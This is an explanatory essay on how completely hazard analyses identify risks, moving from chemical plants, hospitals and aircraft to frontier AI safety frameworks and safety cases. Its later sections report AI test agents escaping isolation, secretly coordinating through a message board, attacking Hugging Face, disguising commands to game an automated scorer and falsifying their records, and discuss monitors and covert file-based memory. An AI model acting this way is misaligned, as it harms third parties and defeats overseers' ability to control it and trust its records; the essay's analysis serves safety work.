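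Some researchers doubt that a probability suits unlisted scenarios. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, Challenges, and Directions of Development for the Issue of Representing Uncertainty*, question whether probabilities can properly represent analysts' knowledge of rare events with catastrophic consequences. They discuss several alternatives. One is to give an interval, such as "between 0 and 1 in 100 a year", without claiming that any value inside it is more believable than another. Another is a possibility measure, which rates how possible each outcome remains given the evidence. Analysts can also describe their knowledge in words.

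An interval shows readers how little the record establishes. A single figure of 1 in 300 looks the same whether it comes from 300 quiet years or from 50 accidents in 15,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick could answer that their method yields a spread of belief rather than a single figure, and that the spread would be wide after the 300 quiet years and narrow after the 50 accidents. But its shape still depends partly on the prior. However, intervals often fail to rank the options. If the residual risk is between 0 and 1 in 100 for one design and between 0 and 1 in 50 for another, either could be safer. Engineers in that position usually fall back on defence in depth.

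Garrick wanted to extend quantitative analysis to global disasters, including those caused by technologies that get out of control, such as machine superintelligence. He acknowledged that people have only indirect evidence, not direct experience, of many such risks. He cited a group of experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford who put the chance of human extinction within a century at 19 percent. That figure is a judgement about the final outcome. In WASH-1400, according to Lewis and colleagues, engineers judged only the individual steps in a sequence, many of which were of a familiar kind, and nobody guessed the overall chance of a core melt.

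## How much hazard analyses miss in practice

Researchers have tried to measure how much hazard lists leave out. They have no full inventory of a system's hazards to check against, so they compare one team's list with a second team's list, the results of another method, or accident records. These sources have gaps too, and the comparison can't detect a hazard that is missing from both sides.

### Two hospital teams with the same task

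In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust separately carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In a hospital FMEA, the components are steps in a patient's care. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed 33 failures that the other found.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' findings with 22 staff-reported incidents involving these drugs. Thirteen, or 59 percent, were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure.

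This looks like a correlated omission, meaning a hazard that several analysts miss for the same reason. Shebl and colleagues don't establish the reason, but they suggest that teams need sources of information beyond their members' own experience. A HAZOP guide word might also have helped, since applying "no" to "give the dose" leads directly to the missing entry.

The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, so the comparison mostly tested whether the teams would list things that had already gone wrong in their own hospitals. The 59 percent figure is based on only 22 incidents, so even if they were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The incidents that matched entries on the lists had caused minor harm at most, so they are weak evidence of how well the teams had covered fatal mistakes.

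The incident record had gaps as well. The researchers invited 56 other staff to review the lists, and three senior doctors replied. One pointed out that the teams had omitted important failures, such as not checking for allergies. None of the 22 recorded incidents involved a missed allergy check either.

### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

In a larger exercise, the European project ASSURANCE, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Every team identified the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the project. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams came from consultancies, research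 institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator, and used methods ranging from HAZOP to checklists.

Those events were broad, such as the rupture of a tank or a pipe. An experienced analyst can find most of them by asking where the ammonia is and how it could get out. The teams also worked from the same documents, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on common assumptions, so they could all have missed a hazard that the documents didn't mention. Human and managerial factors were largely outside the project's scope.

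Lauridsen and colleagues judged completeness only qualitatively, and didn't publish the teams' lists or count how many scenarios the lists had in common. They also warned against applying the reassuring result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. A team can list "pipe ruptures" without the cause an engineer would need to know to prevent them.

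The teams probably disagreed about frequencies partly because some left out causes. Their estimates of how often the arm that connects a truck to the plant would break or come loose ranged from about once in 500 years to once in seven million years. The teams used different data and considered different causes of failure. If a team leaves out an important cause, its estimate will be too low even though the event is on its list.

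Disagreements this large also make significant completeness hard to check. Competent teams' estimates of the frequency of an event they had all listed differ by a factor of 14,000, so nobody can apply the Lewis panel's factor-of-two threshold with much confidence.

### STPA against the older methods

If each method tends to miss different hazards, a better method might find many of those that others miss. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that those methods found, and many more.

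Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a less favourable result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied both methods to a car system that detects obstacles, warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't react. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common, so STPA missed eight that FMEA found and FMEA missed nine that STPA found. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

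This was one analysis by each method on one system, so some of the difference may be due to the analysts. Matching the lists also took judgement, because some STPA hazards were more abstract and each corresponded to two FMEA entries. But the eight extra FMEA hazards are hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do.

A controlled experiment can partly separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups wrote safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to prevent accidents.

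| Technique | "Recall" | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 70 percent | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 60 percent | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 30 percent | 88 minutes |

STPA did best. In the first column, "recall" means each technique's share of all the requirements the students reported, which is why the three figures add up to one. The word usually means the share of everything there is to find that a search finds. If all three techniques had produced the same list, each would have scored a third, whether that list was perfect or contained only a tenth of what there was to find.

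The extra time students spent on STPA accounts for much of its lead over FMEA. STPA's recall was 36 percent higher overall but only about 10 percent higher per minute. The students had little experience of safety analysis and only two hours of training in each technique, so professionals might get different results.

The figures for types of requirement are more useful for judging completeness. On average, a group using STPA missed 30 percent of the types that the techniques found between them. The true share missed may be higher, because the total excludes types that no group found.

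Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison by Leveson and colleagues, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations, which STPA was designed to address. Together, the comparisons give more support for using STPA alongside an older method than for replacing one with the other.

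### Accidents that were not in the safety report

Investigators can also compare an accident with the analysis that preceded it. In 2005, fuel overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded and caused £1 billion of damage. The worst case the site's analysts had identified was a fire in a pool of gasoline, which would have been less severe than the explosion. In 2001, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse, France, killing 30 people. The worst case in the factory's safety reports was a fire in the store.

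Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, call such events "atypical" because they deviate from what analysts normally expect, but they had precedents. Vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s, and many severe ammonium nitrate explosions had occurred several decades earlier. Paltrinieri and colleagues describe these scenarios as "unknown knowns", meaning things that analysts are not aware they could know. Better work could have caught them, as it could most of the failures on Baybutt's list of reasons for missed accidents. Even after Buncefield, similar explosions occurred in 2009 in Puerto Rico and at Jaipur in India.

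Paltrinieri and colleagues propose adding a systematic search of past accidents and published studies to the usual analysis. They tried this on a depot like Buncefield, and the resulting diagram included fuel breaking into droplets as it poured from an overfilled tank. But they already knew about Buncefield, so the trial shows that the method can turn a known accident into an entry on a list. It doesn't show whether a team using the method in 2004 would have predicted the explosion. In *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, Paltrinieri (2012) acknowledges that better hazard identification cannot catch events that nobody has experienced and for which no suitable information exists.

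Some practitioners are much more optimistic. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, maintains that a well-run study finds nearly all major accident scenarios. It attributes most misses to clients who did not agree to a study of startup, shutdown and maintenance. It estimates that 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen outside routine operation, so a study that skips those periods could omit most of the important scenarios. The consultancy has a commercial interest in saying that well-run studies find nearly everything, and the claim is hard to refute because any study that misses a scenario can be called badly run. As with Three Mile Island, whether an accident was "in the report" also depends on how broadly one reads the entries.

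Accident records cannot settle this disagreement, because safeguards change which accidents happen. Suppose that without safeguards, a group of plants would have 100 accidents, 95 from listed hazards and five from unlisted ones. The plants then add safeguards that prevent 99 percent of the accidents from listed hazards and none of the others. On average, about one accident from a listed hazard remains, along with all five from unlisted ones. An investigator would find that the analysts had missed the cause of five accidents out of six, although their lists covered 95 percent of the original risk.

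### Hazards that analysts listed but did not resolve

The loss of a British military aircraft shows why the number of entries in a hazard list can be misleading. On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

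*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the official review, found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 percent "Unclassified". The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. The review also concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In 2009, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the work and apologized.

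The two percentages measure unfinished analysis, not missing entries, because an open hazard is already on the list. A researcher who only counted entries, as in the hospital comparison, would have credited the Nimrod team with every hazard it left unresolved. The review also identified warnings that people could have acted on, including the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

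### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams' hazard lists differ, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of animals in a wild population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) explain in *Use of the capture-recapture technique* how epidemiologists apply the same idea to overlapping lists.

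Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 hazards, or half of them. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 30 entries are half of the total, so the total is 60. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so about 10 are on neither list. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

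Applying this formula to the hospital and car studies gives very different results:

| Comparison | Entries on each list | On both | Different entries | Estimated total | Estimated missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital teams, both using FMEA | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |
| Car system, FMEA and STPA | 21 and 22 | 13 | 30 | 36 | 6 |

By this estimate, the two hospital teams together found 56 percent of the possible failures. That is close to the 59 percent of incidents that matched their lists, but probably by coincidence. The estimate is a share of failure types, not of incidents, and seven of the nine unmatched incidents were of a single type.

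The Good-Turing method, described earlier for upsets at a plant, also applies to hazard lists. Suppose ten analysts make lists with 200 entries in all, and 30 of the hazards are on only one list. Then about 30/200, or 15 percent, of the entries on an eleventh list should be missing from the first ten.

With only two lists, this calculation is too pessimistic. In the hospital study, 66 of the 100 entries were on only one list, but that 66 percent is the share of one team's entries that the other team lacked. A third team's entries would be compared with two earlier lists, so a smaller share would be new. If each team had a 34 percent chance of finding any given failure, about 22 of the third team's 50 entries, or 44 percent, would be new.

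### When the overlap is misleading

The capture-recapture formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose the system in the first example really has 100 hazards, but 40 of them involve a chemical reaction that neither team knows about. The teams still produce lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 60, which implies that 10 hazards are missing when 50 are. The 40 chemical hazards don't change either list, so no calculation based only on the lists can detect them.

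The estimate can be far too low even if each team has some chance of finding every hazard. Suppose half of the 100 hazards are easy to find and half are hard, and the teams work independently:

| Hazards | Number | Chance that a team finds each one | Average found by each team | Average found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 80 percent | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 percent | 5 | 0.5 |
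| All | 100 | | 45 | 32.5 |

The formula gives a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The teams have found about 57 different hazards, so the formula implies that only about five are missing, when the actual number is about 43. A third team like the first two would add only about six new hazards. A manager could easily conclude from that that the list was nearly finished, when about 37 hazards were still missing.

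Teams that have the same training, use the same drawings or rely on the same incident records are likely to spot the same hazards, which can make the formula's total too low. The underestimate could be worse if copies of one AI model draft both lists. If the teams have very different expertise, such as chemists and electricians, their lists may overlap so little that the formula gives too high a total.

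The result also depends on which entries the reviewer counts as the same hazard. Caseley, Guerra and Froom (2006) compared hazard lists that two contractors had written for a military system. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications separately, while the other had a single entry, "human error". Both listed noise, but one description referred only to the operator's hearing, while the other could also cover noise revealing a position to the enemy. In the example with lists of 40 and 30, a generous reviewer who found 24 matches would estimate 50 hazards in total, and a strict one who found 15 would estimate 80.

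Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. El Emam and Laitenberger studied its use with two inspectors, the minimum possible, in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999). Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that several studies had proposed such models, but few had compared their predictions with the actual number of defects remaining. Researchers can make that comparison for a document whose defects they already know, but to make it for a chemical plant or an aircraft, they would need the complete list of hazards that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

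An overlap estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that lists are incomplete. If two careful teams list few of the same hazards, as the hospital teams did, their lists are probably far from complete. But teams whose lists are nearly identical may have found nearly everything or missed the same hazards.

### Everyday failures and rare catastrophes

For everyday failures, the evidence supports using a second team or method, which will often find hazards the first missed, and searching past incidents, which may find more. The gain varies too much between studies to give a typical figure for how much an analysis misses.

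None of these studies measures what share of catastrophic scenarios analysts miss. The hospital incidents were minor, the students produced software requirements, and the car study counted every hazard equally, whether or not it could kill someone. The ammonia teams concentrated on major accidents, but they had only each other's work to compare with. Buncefield and Toulouse prove that analysts sometimes omit catastrophic scenarios already on record, but not how often.

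To measure that share directly, researchers would have to keep a set of hazard lists unchanged and wait for serious accidents. Even if the lists included every accident that occurred, it would take about 60 accidents to show, with 95 percent confidence, that lists of this kind cover at least 95 percent of serious accidents. Vapour clouds exploded at oil depots once every five years, and at that rate 60 accidents would take about 300 years. The depots and their hazards would have changed a great deal by then.

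## How the hazards of frontier AI systems are listed now

Developers of the most capable AI models usually start from a few catastrophes they want to prevent, as someone drawing a fault tree does. They name these in safety frameworks, which are public policies that state which dangers a company tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nine of the companies tracked two to four broad areas of risk, called risk domains. The usual domains are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI itself.

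Within a domain, a company may write threat models. Meta's framework, for example, lists an automated break-in to a company network with up-to-date defences as one outcome, along with a scenario and the abilities a model would need. Only Meta and xAI publish scenarios this concrete. Developers can also look for hazards outside their domains through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for.

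### What the frameworks exclude

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well on exclusions, a company had to cover all the main domains in the research literature or justify any omission with strong reasons based on published research, its own threat modelling or named outside experts. To score well on unknown risks, it had to promise that its own staff and outsiders would conduct an open-ended search before release, and explain why they had enough time, access and expertise.

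| Criterion | Scores |
|---|---|
| Covers the known domains | OpenAI highest at 63 percent, then Google DeepMind at 43 |
| Justifies what it excludes | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10 percent |
| Searches for unknown risks before release | Nine companies at 0, the other three at 10 percent or less |
| Looks for new risks after release | Meta at 63 percent, nobody else above 25 |
| All 65 criteria | From 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 (Anthropic), with a median of 18 |

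The scores measure what companies promise in one document. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the practice wasn't in its framework. A zero therefore means that outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to, though people there may still look for unlisted risks. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, too late for the evaluation. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

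Companies' reasons for excluding risks are more informative than the scores. OpenAI and Meta say they track a risk only if it meets conditions such as being plausible, severe and measurable. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but the last condition excludes any hazard that nobody yet knows how to test for. Cohere excludes risks from AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, partly because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". By that standard, T2's chemists could have excluded the reaction that destroyed their plant, because nobody had published anything on it.

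An early version of OpenAI's framework said its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the current version.

These documents now have legal weight. A company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Such fines may discourage companies from promising an open-ended search for hazards, because they could then be fined for failing to carry it out.

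### Arguing that a model is too weak

A developer can avoid much of the list-making by arguing that its model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "inability" argument from two others, in which the model could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it (control) or developers can rely on the model not to (trustworthiness).

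An inability argument works like the energy bound for the stirred tank. If every route to a disaster requires the same ability, and the model lacks it, then the model cannot cause the disaster by any route, including those nobody has listed. The developer has to measure the ability but doesn't need to list the scenarios.

In practice, the argument still depends on a list of dangers. Barrett and colleagues examine a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this claim into two parts. The first is that the model would not give attackers significant extra help with conventional attacks. Tests can support this, for example by showing that the model does no better than an apprentice on a set of hacking tasks. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template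 relies on monitoring for this part. The developer is supposed to detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

That plan depends on several conditions. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent to three conditions, including that monitoring detects every new attack within a day and that the company actually switches its model off. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 43 percent.

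Even for conventional attacks, the developer has to show that its tests cover every relevant ability and get the model to perform as well as it can. No calculation like the chemist's energy bound sets an upper limit on what a model can do, and someone may improve the model after release with new tools or further training.

Inability arguments also stop working once a model can do the dangerous thing. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of a break-in by its own test agents, that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead, and for that it needs to know how its safeguards could fail.

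### A checklist for doubts

Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who write a safety case will reason toward the conclusion they want. They recommend having people attack the argument in three rounds: first the team itself, then colleagues who didn't work on it, and finally outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. They also provide a checklist of doubts, with an example of how a developer might respond to each. Several concern completeness:

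| Doubt | Example of a response |
|---|---|
| Invalid reasoning | Add a "completeness claim" wherever a step assumes that the team has identified all relevant cases |
| Reliance on whatever comes to mind | Include at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing |
| Black swan events | Run extensive stress tests under improbable but severe conditions |
| Unknown unknowns | Point out the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for unforeseen risks |

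The completeness claim is probably the most useful of these, because a critic can see from it where a missing case would break the argument. A team can satisfy the entry on unknown unknowns merely by having "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable", which it can do without discovering anything. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) had already named untreated hazards as a reason to distrust a safety case, in templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning.

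In the method Barrett and colleagues use, a developer who can't remove a doubt must assess the risk it leaves by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They say nobody can do either convincingly for a new kind of hazard. Monitoring would help, but a developer can't be confident of detecting something it can't describe. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, which is close to what Baybutt and Kletz recommended for chemical plants.

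They also calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each step. For a seven-component fragment of the cyber argument, 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each component. The calculation includes only doubts about steps that are written down, so an omitted hazard wouldn't lower the result.

### STPA for an AI agent

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that developers should use a structured method from engineering. Developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no systematic procedure for identifying hazards in any of the frameworks. Mylius thinks that without such a procedure, a developer cannot be highly certain that it has missed nothing significant.

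Mylius tried STPA, the search for unsafe commands in a control diagram, on a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent, a model that can carry out long tasks with software tools, to run experiments on secret code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The diagram includes the agent, AI monitors that check its work, a human auditor, and the team that can shut everything down. The command "shut down deployment" is unsafe if, for example, the team gives it too late, after the agent has tried to send out code. A less obvious entry in the resulting list is that the agent might store information in files and read it again later, even though the company erases its memory between tasks.

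A brainstorming group could easily overlook that entry, but an analyst working from a control diagram has to ask how each command could fail to have its intended effect. Nobody analysed the same system with AI developers' own methods, so the demonstration doesn't show how much STPA would find that those methods miss. As evidence that STPA works, Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

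The analysis also starts from a threat model of 18 hazards, which Mylius assumes someone has already built. STPA then helps to find causes of one of them, the leak of secret data. If the threat model omits a hazard, the later steps have no direct way of revealing it.

### Criticism from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, question whether AI safety cases resemble the engineering practice they are named after. They write that engineers build a safety case from the start of a design until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly write theirs for a finished model, to justify releasing it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that nobody would accept it as safe merely because it hadn't crashed in tests.

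Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. One influential AI framework covers only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a known hazard, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only once the damage passes a billion dollars, and who decides.

The AI researchers have some good replies, though Feakins and colleagues report them only briefly. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote that framework, say they deliberately focused on deployment decisions and that others could adapt it to training decisions. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and an argument limited to that decision is easier to check. Buhl and colleagues admitted that there was "still little clarity" about what such safety cases would look like. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce highly reliable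 safety cases and would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence.

Feakins and colleagues concede that many of engineering's quantitative methods may not work on systems this uncertain. Their worked example starts with two hazardous events: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. They took both from the AI literature, so the example shows how to argue about listed hazards over a system's whole life, but not how to find others.

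### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many were stuck, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

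Parts of this event were on earlier lists. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the controls around its test agents were meant to address risks including "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework already listed the undermining of safeguards as a risk. METR had also warned about agents running without permission. In an earlier report, quoted in Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*, it expected such "rogue deployments" to become substantially more robust within months.

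Some of the closest entries are in Mylius's paper, published ten months before the break-in. One hazard it lists is that an agent "creates unauthorized communication channels". Its entry about an agent that stores information in files also looks prescient, since OpenAI found that the forbidden communication often began when one agent left a note as a memory aid and others found it. But Mylius was analysing how one agent might leak its owner's secrets. The analysis covers only losses to the AI company and excludes everything before deployment, including tests.

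None of these entries describes hundreds of agents with separate tasks joining forces to attack another company. OpenAI calls the coordination "unexpected" and describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Before joining METR's investigation, Cotra knew that a break-in had occurred but made five mistaken assumptions about it, listed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra thought a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers, and had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

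As at Three Mile Island, the list included the broad categories but not the specific event. An engineer who reads "unauthorized network activity" will restrict the network, as OpenAI had done, but the entry gives no reason to ask what agents could achieve by pooling their work. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so an inability argument based on tests of single agents would have underestimated what they could do.

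OpenAI also had warnings that could have made the general entry specific. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the board again, and they decided the test did not need to stop. Another incident on July 5 led to repairs, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realize how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on July 7. A better list would have helped only if someone had been responsible for adding such observations to it and acting on them.

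OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on these tests. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety case about release would not have covered it. This supports the York criticism of the focus on deployment. The incident is also a problem for inability arguments, which depend on tests like these.

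### What outside reviewers may examine

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because the records were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier episodes during training, although one would look there for the reasons nobody recognized the hazard in time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. According to Cotra, the investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify their own records. Since the investigators made such an important finding so late, they probably did not find everything.

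METR has since proposed broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

Reviews before an accident are less developed. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 percent for having outsiders check its threat models, and gave five companies zero. Anthropic's framework promised a roughly annual outside review, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that the company followed its process for listing risks, but has no mandate to identify risks missing from the list.

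### What a tank has that an AI agent lacks

Engineering methods depend on facts about a system that AI developers often don't have. A HAZOP team needs to know what the designers intended, such as the flow through a cooling valve. A general-purpose agent may receive almost any request, and the line between good and bad behaviour can be unclear even to its makers. OpenAI notes that it sometimes wants an agent to find shortcuts. It also wants agents to persist, but persistence on impossible tasks contributed to the break-in. The guide word "more" would still have been useful, since a team considering "more persistence than intended" would readily think of an agent that won't give up.

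The tank also has a fixed number of parts, whereas an agent's surroundings include whatever it can reach. The agents in July used services belonging to companies that had nothing to do with the test. An analyst can draw a boundary around the developer's own computers, as Mylius did, and list every hazard inside it, but the agents' targets included systems outside it.

Experience is also a weaker guide. Estimates based on past upsets assume that future ones will have the same mix of types, but each new model changes that mix. Cotra recalls that only six months earlier, the typical published case of an AI cheating on its tests involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. A list based on those cases would have contained little about coordination between agents.

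The largest difference is that agents pursue goals. Suppose three barriers each have 100 possible points of entry, one of which is unlocked. A random fault gets through all three once in a million times. An agent that can work on one barrier at a time needs at most 300 attempts, and a group of agents that share their results can divide those attempts among themselves. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities, as one would for the tank, therefore gives far too low a probability that all three will fail. Security engineers are used to opponents who search for weaknesses, but Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields.

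An AI agent's goals can also distort the evidence of what it did. A broken thermometer may mislead accident investigators, but its errors don't depend on what they are looking for. In about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated, agents had disguised at least one command as a different one. These disguises were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. The investigators relied mainly on the same records to learn what the agents had done.

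## How well AI systems find hazards

Several of Baybutt's reasons for missed accidents, such as tiredness and boredom, apply much less to a computer. A computer can examine the last cell of a large table as carefully as the first, and it can search more accident reports than any team could read. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, a tool that searches past incidents. The user enters a plant's equipment and chemicals, and the tool retrieves relevant incidents from a database, identifies their causes and suggests questions for the HAZOP team. It might have prompted the analysts at Buncefield to consider a vapour cloud explosion, since these had already happened at other depots.

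In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sort risks by whether the safety analysts know about them and whether a language model does. A model can help most with hazards that are in the literature but that the team has overlooked. The analysts can supply hazards specific to their system, but hazards that neither knows about would still be missing. This scheme treats the model as a store of knowledge, though a model might also reason from known facts to a hazard that nobody has recorded. That ability would matter most for completeness, and it is much harder to test than the model's knowledge.

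### Automated HAZOP before language models

Engineers have tried to automate hazard analysis since the 1970s. Early programs represented a plant as a network of variables, with arrows showing how each one affects others. If less cooling water raises the temperature, and a higher temperature raises the pressure, a program can follow the arrows from "cooling water, less" to "pressure, more". Later expert systems added rules for each type of equipment, such as how a pump can fail.

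These programs did not replace the HAZOP team, partly because somebody had to build the network first. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, point out that all the automated methods need a human analyst to develop a sophisticated model of the system, which takes much of the expertise and time that automation was meant to save. The programs could also produce many wrong or useless scenarios, as the developers of one early system reported. A program could follow only the arrows that someone had drawn. If the engineers at T2 had built such a network, it would have had no arrow from high temperature to a reaction between the sodium and the solvent.

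Language models remove the first of these obstacles, because they accept ordinary prose and drawings. Diemert and Weber proposed that analysts brainstorm with a language model by asking it whether a particular condition could contribute to a particular hazard, then reviewing its answers. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that fewer than half of the outputs in Diemert and Weber's early evaluation were correct.

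### Convincing text and valid hazards

A model can produce a worksheet that looks like an expert's but is mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same piping drawing and asked each for a full HAZOP. All four worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. Similar text can describe very different accidents, since "valve fails open" and "valve fails closed" share most of their words. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but an engineer would still have to pick out the valid scenarios.

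Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 cases from hazard workshops in the car industry and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. Every case involved the same malfunction, in which a car accelerates or pulls when it shouldn't. The prompt named the malfunction and described a traffic situation, and the models had to explain how harm could result and who was at risk. They nearly always identified the right people, but the best score for matching the engineers' account of how the harm would happen was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common fault was leaving out an important detail of the situation.

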